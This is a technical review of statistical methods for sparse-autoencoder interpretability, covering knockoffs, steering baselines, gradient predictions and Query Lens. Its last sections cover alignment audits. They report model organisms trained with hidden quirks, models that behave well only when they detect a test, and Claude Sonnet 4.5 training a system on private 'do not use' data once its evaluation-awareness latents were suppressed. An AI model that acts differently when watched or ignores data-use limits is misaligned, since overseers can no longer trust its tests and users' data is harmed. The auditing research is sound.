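(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

and select every latent with W of at least t.

A latent that adds nothing to the prediction is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. If 30 latents have a W of at least 0.4 and two have a W of −0.4 or below, the ratio is (1 + 2)/30, or 10%, and the knockoff filter selects all 30.

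The threshold in the study was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. For the ratio to be at most 10%, no more than 11 latents can have had a W of −0.158 or below. This imbalance is good evidence that many of the selected latents carry information about sentiment.

Two other figures in the paper would be large even for pure noise, because both compare groups that the researcher formed by sorting on W. The paper reports that the average W of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and that the two groups differ by a Cohen's d of 1.79. If someone drew 512 random numbers from a Gaussian and selected the top quarter, the ratio would be about 2 and d would be about 2.7, which is higher than the reported d.

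The guarantee of a 10% false discovery rate depends on the knockoffs being realistic. The paper generates them from a Gaussian distribution that matches the averages and correlations of the real latents. But SAE latents are never negative and are exactly zero much of the time, while Gaussian knockoffs are often negative and almost never exactly zero. For example, the latent with the third-highest W is active on only 5% of the sentences, so it is zero on the other 95%. Because of this mismatch, a useless latent and its knockoff are not interchangeable, and the latent's W may be more likely to have one sign than the other. The actual false discovery rate could therefore be higher or lower than 10%. A simulation could settle this by generating artificial labels from 50 known latents, running the procedure, and counting how many selected latents are not among the 50.

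The paper's most striking claim is that about 75% of the latents it examined carry no relevant signal. This doesn't follow from the results, for several reasons:

- The threshold limits false positives and places no limit on missed latents. Of the 512 latents, 332 have a positive W and 180 do not. If useless latents are equally likely to fall on either side, at least about 150 latents are useful. The 129 selected latents contain about 116 true ones at the target rate, so the procedure probably missed dozens.
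- The method tests whether a latent adds information to the other 511. If two latents both respond to "terrible", each makes the other unnecessary, and the procedure can reject both even though both indicate a bad review.
- The knockoffs may be too similar to the originals. One setting controls how different all of them are, and its upper limit depends on the most redundant combination of latents. A few near-duplicates can make every knockoff almost a copy, and the classifier then has little basis for preferring the original.

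The figure also covers only 1.6% of the dictionary. Choosing latents by activity doesn't inflate the false discovery rate, because the choice ignores the sentiment labels, but it excludes rare latents, which may be the most interesting ones in a search for deception. Knockoffs are also unsuited to finding just a few latents. The ratio in step 5 can't fall to a 10% target unless at least ten latents pass, so a search in which only three latents matter will usually return either nothing or a list that is mostly false.

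People write the labels for film reviews, but in a search for latents linked to a model's behaviour, the label is often something the model did. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) points out that a network's inputs completely determine its output, and that changing any one input changes the output at least slightly. Knockoffs test the null hypothesis that a variable has no connection to the outcome once the others are known. For a network's output, that hypothesis is false for every variable, so rejecting it is uninformative.

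One proposed method repeatedly replaces part of the input with plausible alternatives and tests whether the original output is more extreme than the resulting outputs. The p-value uses the same formula as a permutation test, with replacements in place of shuffles. The method tests parts of an image or a text rather than latents. It also reruns the model for every replacement, so it is an experiment on the model rather than an analysis of stored activations.

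## Whether a significant pattern predicts what an intervention does

A latent can pass a strict chance test without causing the behaviour that accompanies it. For example, removing the latent that marked GPT-2's failures on sentences about keys fixed none of those failures. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a less obvious problem, in which a latent changes what the model writes, but not in the way its label suggests.

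The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small chat model, 20 introspective prompts such as "what fascinates you?" and 20 practical ones, such as how to change a tyre, and collected 100 answers to each. About 82% of the introspective answers contained at least one of eight words such as "consciousness" and "existence". They compared these 1,633 answers with 1,994 practical ones. The largest difference in average activation among about 32,000 latents was 31.55. The researchers then shuffled the answers between the groups 200 times and recorded the largest difference each time, as in the largest-statistic test. The shuffled values averaged 1.43 and none reached 31.55, so the p-value is 1/201, or just under 0.005.

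Luck can't explain a difference of this size, but few people would doubt that answers about consciousness and answers about tyres activate different latents. The shuffles also treat 100 answers to one question as independent, which makes the shuffled differences too small. The test covers only activation, so the researchers had to change the latents to find out what those latents do.

### Steering a latent for disclaimers

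Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered the model by adding a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream at every token:

h′ = h + c·ŵ

Here ŵ is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, and the coefficient c sets the steering strength. A negative c pushes the activation the opposite way. The steered latents ranked high on a related score, but the difference of 31.55 belongs to a different latent, 32345.

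| Latent and label | Share of answers with | c = −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26221, "AI self-disclaimer" | A disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |
| 22082, "humans creating art" | Philosophical words | 0% | 10% | 50% | 99% | 92% |
| 2932, "metaphysical questions" | Philosophical words | 3% | 18% | 49% | 51% | 1% |

Raising the coefficient on latent 22082 almost always produces more philosophical words. The sudden drop for latent 2932 at +1000 happens because the output breaks down, with 89% of the answers there being word loops or similar nonsense.

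The label for latent 26221 comes from answers that typically begin "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but". Surprisingly, amplifying the latent at +500 made these disclaimers much rarer, and the model described itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". This should not happen if the latent simply produces such disclaimers. However, only 12 of the 96 answers at that strength had normally varied wording without repeated phrases, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

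A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B-it, number 3997, gave a cleaner result. At c = −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, the share written mainly as "we" rose from 6% to 100%, and the vocabulary stayed as varied as in normal answers. Suppressing a latent labeled as disclaimers should reduce them, but the label doesn't cover the switch to "we". The 61% of answers with a disclaimer also used "we", which suggests that the label is incomplete rather than wrong.

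Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on top-activating text can describe when a latent is active without describing what it causes. That is a fair conclusion about steering, but they used extremely large coefficients for Qwen. The top-ranked latent, 29108, averaged only about 12 units more activation on the philosophical answers than on the practical ones. If its decoder direction has a length of about 1, as is common for this type of SAE, a coefficient of 500 is about forty times that difference. A label could accurately describe the latent's effect at ordinary activation levels and still fail at such large coefficients.

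Nobody knows how often labels fail this way. The researchers screened 50 of Qwen's latents using a rule they had fixed in advance. The rule flagged one latent, which they rejected after reading its outputs. But the rule missed latent 26221, and Qwen's text was usually repetitive at the strengths that changed its style, so we can't estimate a rate from the screen.

### Why activations alone can't fix the effect

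In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts generally don't determine the effect of an intervention. Collecting more of this data would therefore not necessarily help predict that effect.

In one example, an activation vector has two numbers, which are always equal on natural text, and the model's output is the second number. A researcher who plots the output against the first number will find a perfect linear fit with slope 1, yet changing the first number alone doesn't change the output. The same data would also fit a model whose output is the first number, or one whose output is five times the first minus four times the second. Raising only the first number by 1 would change the output by 0, 1 and 5 in these three models, respectively. No correlation, t-test or permutation test can distinguish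 the models, because all three produce identical data on natural text.

Steering creates the same difficulty in a real model. It moves an activation along one decoder direction, whereas natural text changes many parts of the activation together, so steering may produce activations that no prompt would. In the paper's evaluation, nearly all of a typical steering change was in directions along which the observed prompts didn't vary. This is partly because each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, and eleven points can differ along only ten independent directions.

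Anyone with the model's weights can get the missing information from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each part of the activation changes. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Multiplying the gradient by the planned change in activation predicts the intervention's effect.

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with those of linear probes, which extrapolate from how the output varies with a latent's activity across prompts. They used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The latents had passed a significance test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction applied within each task. The researchers removed each latent and checked whether the probability of the right answer rose or fell as predicted.

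| Model | Gradient predicted the right sign | Probe predicted the right sign | Probe predicted almost no effect, but the gradient did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 37% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 4% |

The probes score below the 50% expected from guessing because a prediction of exactly zero counts as wrong. They read only the last position of the prompt, so they predict zero for any latent that is active only at earlier positions. This puts probes at a disadvantage, but the comparison is still good evidence for using gradients, which were right more than nine times out of ten.

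Significance was also a poor guide to which latent mattered most. The latent with the strongest test statistic had the largest steering effect in 3 of the 28 combinations of model and task compared across the four models. The latent with the largest gradient prediction had the largest steering effect in 16.

A prompt about Turkey illustrates the difference. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 0.349 of the time. Removing the latent that ranked first in the significance search hardly changed this probability. Removing the one that ranked 23rd of 39 raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The gradient predicted both results. The researchers chose this prompt afterwards, using a rule that required a contrast between the two methods, so it is not a typical case.

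Gradients describe small changes, so they predict the effects of large interventions less accurately. Their predictions matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, and usually still had the right sign when the step was as large as a latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, most predictions were wrong by more than half.

### Direct and indirect effects

A latent can affect the output along many paths. On the direct path, its decoder direction stays in the residual stream until the unembedding matrix maps it to logits. On an indirect path, a later attention or MLP block (the two parts of each layer) responds to the latent by adding something else to the stream. Logit weights measure only the direct path.

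Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write this out as a formula. Suppose only two blocks remain after the latent. Let J₁ and J₂ be matrices that describe how each block's output changes when its input changes slightly. Leaving aside the final rescaling, a small increase in the latent's activation changes the logits in proportion to

W_U (I + J₂)(I + J₁) d = W_U d + W_U J₁ d + W_U J₂ d + W_U J₂ J₁ d

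where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first term on the right is the latent's logit weights. The next two are the effects through one block, and the last is the effect through both in turn. The number of terms doubles with each block. For latent 20156, the "dashboard" latent, 32 layers with two blocks each come later, which makes 2⁶⁴ paths, and the dashboard shows one. Most of the others are probably negligible, but their sum need not be.

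Query Lens computes the whole product instead of only its first term. This requires running some text through the model because the J matrices depend on the activations, but the choice of text hardly changes the resulting token lists. Another version starts from the direction that activates the latent and works backwards to the input tokens that would make the latent more active.

Query Lens makes some unreadable latents readable. One latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small has the top tokens " resil", "soDeliveryDate" and a row of angle brackets. With Query Lens, its top tokens are " forestry", " deforestation", " forests" and " WWF".

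To check the lists against the model's behaviour, Lee and colleagues amplified latents after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. They then counted how many of these each method had included in its own list of 25.

| Model | Logit weights | Query Lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
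| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

Query Lens had a greater advantage for latents further from the output, as expected if later layers cause the difference. The last two gains are small relative to their margins of error of about one percentage point.

The first column matters more to dashboard readers. For GPT-2 small, the 12.6% overlap is about 250 times what we would expect from a random list, so top tokens carry information about what a latent promotes. But that overlap is about three tokens out of 25. The measure may be somewhat unfair to both methods, because a token already near the top of the ranking has little room to rise and so can't count as promoted.

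Lee and colleagues compare Query Lens with other ways of reading latents, but not with random directions. Later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others, so they could produce a coherent list even from a random direction. Running a few hundred random directions through Query Lens would show how often that happens.

The Jacobian lens, another method from 2026, also includes later layers. According to the interpretability review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it averages the effect of a small change over many prompts and positions, including the effect on later positions in the text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) points out that the causal interpretation is valid only close to the activation where the effect is computed, but the lens averages over many activations.

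Many latents do different things in different contexts, which makes an average misleading. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same latent in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Across the three SAE designs they tested on the middle of Gemma-2-2B, few latents changed the logits in a consistent direction.

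The latents involved in recalling which country a city is in had fairly structured effects, though usually along several directions. The effects of latents involved in copying a word from earlier in the prompt were mostly scattered. This makes sense because a latent that helps to copy should promote whatever word the prompt contains, so its dashboard could never list the right tokens, however many paths the calculation included.

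### Latents that detect a word and latents that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate latents that respond to a concept from latents that make the model write about it. They give each latent two scores, both based on its top 20 tokens:

- The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also among its top tokens.
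- The output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of its top tokens after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

They scored 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. Few latents scored highly on both.

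A latent in layer 8 of one model has the top tokens "PRIMARY", " Primary" and " primary". It activates on the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 with "hair" as its top token has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it to a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

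Latent 20156 is another early-layer Gemma 2 latent whose top tokens match the word that activates it, so amplifying it would probably make the model continue as though it had just read "dashboard" rather than write the word. A match between the activating text and the top tokens is evidence about what the latent detects, but in these models it is, if anything, a sign that the latent doesn't produce those tokens.

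Liu and Deng seem to have found the opposite. They removed latents with coherent top tokens from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each on the prompt that activated it most, and measured the change in the logit of the latent's top token. As a baseline, they removed another latent that had no coherent top tokens but was active at the same layer and position and had a decoder direction of about the same length. The coherent latent had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for coherent latents and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

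The two results are compatible because a large change in a logit can have no visible effect on the text. Just after the word "primary", the model is very unlikely to write "primary" again. Removing the latent might lower that token's logit by 3, which divides its odds by about 20, but a drop from one in a million to one in 20 million wouldn't noticeably change the model's writing. Liu and Deng show that the direct path works as the logit weights predict, and Arad and colleagues show that this effect often isn't enough to change what the model writes.

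The output score is useful for choosing latents to steer, though less so than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a steering benchmark, but this compares the filtered latents with scores from an earlier paper. When Arad and colleagues ran the unfiltered latents themselves, those latents scored higher than in the earlier paper. Filtering then raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (an 86% gain) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). A latent with a low output score may still have an effect, because the score covers only the latent's own top tokens and would miss a latent that acts through later layers on other words.

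### Baselines for an intervention

An intervention needs its own null baseline, because almost any large change to a model's activations will alter its output. The simplest is a random direction of equal size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used this baseline to study three Qwen latents together: the disclaimer latent (26221), the top-ranked latent (29108), which they labelled "philosophy-of-mind", and a third labelled "wonder/cosmos". Steering against all three, with c = −500 for each, made the model fill a soup recipe with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+".

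A random direction with the same coefficient would have been too weak a comparison, because the three latents' vectors, each of length 1, added up to a vector of length 1.91. They were not quite perpendicular; perpendicular vectors would have given √3, or 1.73. The researchers therefore used c = −1000 for the random directions, which lengthened and rotated the activations about as much as the three latents did. They also tried five other sets of three latents that were active on practical answers but unrelated to philosophy.

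| Change to the model | Answers with placeholder codes | Answers that failed a general test for broken text |
|---|---|---|
| The three latents | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4% |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 9% |
| Five other sets of three latents | 0 of 360 | 8% to 54% |

The placeholder codes clearly depend on the direction of the change, not just its size. But the detector for them matches exactly the kind of code that the three latents produced, so the researchers seem to have written it after seeing those answers. This is like testing the set "digits" after noticing four numbers in a top ten. On the general test, the three latents did less damage than the baselines.

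The other two models provide better evidence because the general test separates the conditions in both. In Gemma, 58% of practical answers broke down when the researchers steered three latents together, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama, the figures were 21% and 0%. But both comparisons used only five random directions. If each direction counts as one shuffle, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, no matter how many answers the researchers collect for each direction. With 50 directions, it is 1/51, or about 0.02.

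The Llama results also show why steering effects should be compared using pushes of the same size. With the same negative coefficient, steering one latent broke none of the practical answers, while steering three broke 21%. When the researchers made the single latent's push as large as the combined one, it broke 12.5%. The remaining difference was within the margin of error, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that the latents work together.

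Other latents make a stricter baseline than random directions, especially when they are active at the same position, as in Liu and Deng's pairs. A random direction may do little because the model never uses it. If an equally active latent from the same layer also does little, the effect is more likely to be specific to the latent under study. The studies differ in how much of this they cover:

| Study | What it compared the chosen latents with | Strengths |
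|---|---|---|
| Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen | Random directions of equal size, and unrelated sets of latents | Several, positive and negative |
| Liu and Deng | A latent of equal decoder length, active at the same position | Removal only |
| Arad and colleagues | Randomly chosen groups of latents | Several, keeping the best |
| Guo and colleagues | Latents chosen by other statistics | Removal, and steps from small to five times the highest activation |

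Researchers need to test several strengths because a single one can mislead. Tested only at c = −500, Qwen's disclaimer latent would have seemed to fit its label, since there were slightly fewer disclaimers than normal. But reporting the best of ten strengths is another search, so each random direction should get the same ten attempts. Researchers also have to check that the text is still normal at each strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that the usual detectors, which look for repeated words and very short answers, missed some cases where vocabulary variety had fallen to a third of normal.

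Removing a latent tests whether it contributes to the model's normal behaviour, while amplifying it tests whether someone could use it to control the model. Lee and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits fell most when they removed a latent on ordinary text. Depending on the model, only 3% to 6% of the tokens that rose most when they amplified the latent after neutral openings were on that list. The overlap was larger for tokens chosen by logit weight.

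If a researcher removes a latent by replacing the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that latent, the output changes partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. Hoang and colleagues avoid this by comparing reconstructions with and without the latent, so both include the reconstruction error. Liu and Deng's method amounts to subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activation, which leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

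## Token evidence in alignment audits

An alignment audit checks a model for hidden aims, deception or other behaviour its developers don't want. Auditors can read a model's answers, but a model that detects a test might behave well only during the test. Latents and token lists are an attractive second source of evidence because they come from inside the model.

The simplest mistake is to treat a latent for deception as evidence of a deceptive model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) described latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, power-seeking and other worrying subjects, and Anthropic's researchers cautioned against reading much into their existence. A model has to represent lying to summarise a novel about a liar. Later audits make narrower claims that researchers can test, such as that training strengthened a latent or that suppressing one changes behaviour.

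### Counting relevant tokens

Researchers can test whether token lists reveal hidden behaviour by training a model to have a known behaviour. Such a model is called a model organism. Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 of them in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six gave bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had a preference for cats.

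Their measure, token relevance, works like this:

1. Run 10,000 unrelated texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, and record the activations of the middle layer at the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences over all texts, separately for each position.
3. Turn each average into a list of 20 tokens. One method rescales it and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it at the end of a prompt that repeats words ("man → man", "hello → hello") and records which tokens the model predicts next.
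4. Give GPT-5 mini a description of the trained behaviour and the most common tokens in the training data, and ask which of the 20 are relevant. A token counts only if the judge picks it in all three of three attempts.
5. Report the highest share of relevant tokens at any of the five positions.

With Patchscope, 20% to 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the behaviour and the model. For a model with false beliefs about cakes, the list included "Culinary", "masterful" and the Korean words for "you", "art" and "science". Someone who knew nothing about the training might guess that it involved cooking, but most of these words fit many other subjects.

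Two selection steps raise the scores. A language model chooses Patchscope's scale for the inserted vector, picking from 30 options the one whose tokens look most coherent. The final score is the best of five positions. A random direction would also look better than usual if it were given the same 150 combinations of scale and position.

Subtracting the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's produced many more relevant tokens than using either model's average activations alone. GPT-5 mini judged relevance for the main results, and the finding held when Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge instead. The three judges agreed only moderately on individual tokens (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), and GPT-5 mini marked the most tokens as relevant.

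An intervention also supports the result. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference with the original model's, and the model became worse at predicting its training documents. As a baseline, they made the same replacement along differences between the original model's activations at random pairs of positions, and the effects were much smaller. They didn't use uniformly random directions because those would have been too weak a baseline.

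### What a judge finds in an unrelated list

A judge who knows the answer will find some relevant tokens in almost any list. Even annotators who didn't know what to look for saw patterns in random directions of BERT as often as in its neurons.

Minder and colleagues found clear cases of this. One behaviour involved a comment in code, and Patchscope produced many coding tokens from the first position of Gemma 3 1B, even in the original model. The judge marked many of these tokens as relevant, so the researchers left this behaviour out of their main token results.

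The researchers also compared base models with their chat versions, giving the judge only a general description of chat training. In the activations of the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, the judge marked seven tokens as relevant, including "#", "package", "import" and "def". The researchers classed these as false positives. For Qwen3 1.7B, the judge marked seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition" and "on the basis of", all from one position. Seven out of 20 tokens is 35%, well within the range for the deliberately trained behaviours.

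The most direct way to measure this error is to give the same judge tokens from a model trained for an unrelated behaviour. Suppose a judge looking for cake-related tokens marks 15% of those from a model trained to bring up submarines. A score of 20% for the cake model would then be weak evidence of a cake-specific effect. This comparison accounts for lenient marking, coincidences in vocabulary and any tokens that fine-tuning tends to promote whatever its subject. A model without the fine-tuning provides a baseline for themes present beforehand, but not for the general effects of fine-tuning.

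Withholding the answer from the judge tests whether the evidence is enough to identify the behaviour. Minder and colleagues did this with a GPT-5 agent that received the token lists and some text written under steering. A grader that had the answer scored the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5.

| Evidence available to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens and steered text, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
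| Tokens and steered text, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 usually means that the agent found the general subject. Such a grade is much better evidence than the relevance scores, though the steered text may have contributed more to it than the tokens did. The false alarm rate is also unknown, because every model the agent examined had been fine-tuned for something, so an agent that always reported a hidden aim would not have been marked down.

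### The same behaviour with different tokens

A model organism may also be easier to interpret than a model that acquired the same behaviour naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted the amount of training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

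Some models learned from preference pairs, in which one of two answers is marked as better. Others learned from example conversations or synthetic documents. In the most realistic method, the researchers added the quirk to a small part of the preference data from the model's original training.

Each model's score is based on the 100 most probable tokens when the unembedding matrix is applied to the activation difference. The score is the total probability of the tokens that a judge considered relevant, averaged over 35 positions. These are the results for submarines in the last two layers of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 16 layers. "Mixed" means that half the training data was unrelated to the quirk.

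| Training method | Answers showing the quirk | Relevant probability, layer 14 | Relevant probability, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs in the original training | 81% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Later preference pairs, mixed | 78% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Later preference pairs, unmixed | 75% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Example conversations, mixed | 77% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Example conversations, unmixed | 75% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

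At layer 15, the scores differ by a factor of 20 between models that behave almost identically. The model with the highest score there has the lowest score at layer 14, so an auditor who looked only at layer 14 would have ranked the models very differently. Without subtracting the original model, the relevant probability at layer 15 was at most 0.000012, so an auditor with no earlier version for comparison would see almost nothing.

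The realistic method often produced the models that were hardest to read, but the rankings otherwise varied by quirk. Training a different model on the first model's answers copied the quirk but made it even harder to detect. The researchers tested this with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. An investigator who read these descriptions without knowing the quirk identified it 41% of the time in the original models and 16% of the time in the copies.

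Szablewski and colleagues also compared against unrelated behaviours by applying the judge for each quirk to models with the other quirks. They used the upper end of the resulting scores as a noise floor, and scores from token lists were often below it. In layer 7, for example, the model that had learned to prefer Italian food in its original training gave relevant tokens a probability of 0.024, which was below the floor. Two of the quirks involve food, however, so the cake models may have raised the floor for Italian food with tokens that really are about eating. A behaviour unrelated to the quirk being judged would make a cleaner comparison.

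Activation oracles had a false positive rate of at most 6.4% in layer 7 and zero in layer 14. Almost all the false positives came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. The submarine judge evidently flagged descriptions of that prompt because they sounded military.

SAE labels did worse. The researchers ran 50 general prompts through 12 of their Gemma models, took the 150 latents whose activation had increased most relative to the original model, and had a judge assess whether the latents' Neuronpedia labels were relevant. Only one of the 12 models scored above the noise floor, with 6.2% relevant labels against a floor of 5.7%. The floor was the estimated 95th percentile of the scores for unrelated quirks, so even if the labels contained no information, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of 12 independent models passed.

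On prompts about military topics, all five submarine models exceeded the floor, but an auditor would have to know the subject already to choose those prompts. When the researchers ranked latents by activation instead of by the change in activation, the unmodified Gemma model exceeded the floor too. Its submarine latents were active because the prompts were about the military, not because it had a quirk.

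The two studies got different results from mixing unrelated data into the training. Minder and colleagues found that adding even a tenth as much unrelated text made the tokens much less readable. Szablewski and colleagues added an equal amount, and in eight comparisons with activation oracles it lowered accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. One reason may be that only the second study kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In the first, some models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well when the data was mixed, so part of the drop in readability may reflect weaker learning.

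*The Model Organism Lottery* studies harmless quirks in models with only about a billion parameters, so its exact numbers may not apply to a large model that deceives people. But it gives a strong reason not to trust an auditing method that has succeeded on only one kind of model organism.

### Vectors for caution and vectors for arithmetic

The type of behaviour also affects how readable the tokens are. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied models that can state facts they were never directly trained on. For example, a model trained to choose the safe option in many small dilemmas can describe itself as cautious. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B by adding a few trainable weights to one layer, and found that these weights did little more than add the same vector to the activations every time. The researchers then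 looked at that vector's top tokens.

Six of the safe model's top ten tokens in layer 22 were words for reducing or lowering, in several languages. The other four were "cautious", "cautions", a Hindi word for "if" and "clarinet". The researchers describe many of the ten as related to caution. A strict judge would count two as related, and a generous one, who treated reducing as a form of caution, would count eight. The six words for reducing are translations of one another, so they amount to fewer than six independent pieces of evidence.

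The researchers judged the tokens by hand for layers 20 to 29, for both risky and safe models. The main text has no comparison with random directions, but it does show that the share of related tokens roughly followed how well fine-tuning each layer worked. This is a useful substitute because a judge who was merely generous should have found related tokens in every layer.

Vectors for the other tasks had no readable tokens. In one task, the model learned which real city had the codename "City 12345" from its distances to other cities. In another, it learned a function such as 3x + 2 from examples and could then describe it. Even though the vector for this function had unreadable tokens, Wang and colleagues showed that it worked when they added it to the original model, but less well than the full fine-tuning.

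The difference may come partly from depth. The best layer was 22 for caution, 15 for Tokyo and 2 for the function that multiplies by three and adds two, and the unembedding matrix is a poor guide to early layers. Caution also has its own vocabulary, which the function lacks. Some hidden aims may be more like the function than like caution. For instance, a plan to behave well only during tests need not promote any particular word.

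### Latents for deception and for being tested

Companies that develop large models publish system cards, which describe the tests they ran before release. Anthropic has used latents as evidence in several of its own. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) and *Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) both cover evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Tim Hua's Shortform* discusses both assessments from the perspective of an outside researcher working on the same problem. The online notes *White-Box Interpretability* and *Section 4b* summarise the card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026). An independent study, *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession*, examines a model organism that Anthropic trained to be deceptive.

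| Model | How researchers chose the latents or vectors | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Latents related to testing, some of which had become more active during training, and vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts | Random latents, changed by the same amount |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Latents related to testing, and contrasting prompts | Hua mentions none |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress | The notes mention none |
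| Deceptive model organism | A search for latents that differ between concealing and confessing | Bonferroni correction and the base model |

The assessment of Sonnet 4.5 is the most thorough. The model often said it was being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well only for that reason. In 50 simulated scenarios, researchers suppressed vectors for evaluation awareness and had another model look for misconduct. Suppressing a latent for "fake or suspicious content" made the model less likely to mention testing and more likely to misbehave. In one scenario, it trained a system on private user data marked "do not use", which it normally refused to do.

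The strongest of these effects were significantly larger than those of random latents, so they weren't just the result of disturbing the model. But the researchers tried several vectors, so the fair comparison is with the strongest effect from the same number of random latents.

Comparing the vectors with random latents also can't show what the vectors represent. Anthropic acknowledges that a vector might combine awareness of testing with ethical behaviour, in which case suppressing it would cause misconduct directly. Such a vector would also have a larger effect than random latents. Anthropic considers this explanation less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the latents' dashboards don't suggest ethics. Its argument therefore depends on reading the dashboards correctly.

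The latents explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. Anthropic took 1,000 responses by an earlier version of the model to 100 prompts and tested whether four latents could predict which were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention testing, the latents predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. The effect of suppression also varied between tests, and it didn't make Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 in any of the simulated scenarios. The evidence supports the limited claim that awareness of testing contributed to the model's good behaviour, which is roughly what Anthropic claims.

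The same kind of latent had a different effect in the next model, Opus 4.5. According to Hua, suppressing evaluation awareness again reduced the model's remarks about testing but had little effect on misconduct. Hua tentatively suggests that a change in training had made the model less dependent on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well. A reply to Hua raises the possibility that suppression can stop a model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one. Either way, a label that describes a latent well in one model doesn't show what a similar latent will do in the next.

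The notes on Mythos Preview describe a system that searched transcripts from training for latent activations in the 99th percentile. One latent, labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. This is a reasonable way to screen transcripts, because a person can read them and judge the behaviour directly. However, the number of flagged transcripts would mean little. If the percentile comes from the same collection of transcripts, each latent flags 1% of them whether or not anything went wrong, and 20 independent latents would together flag about 18%.

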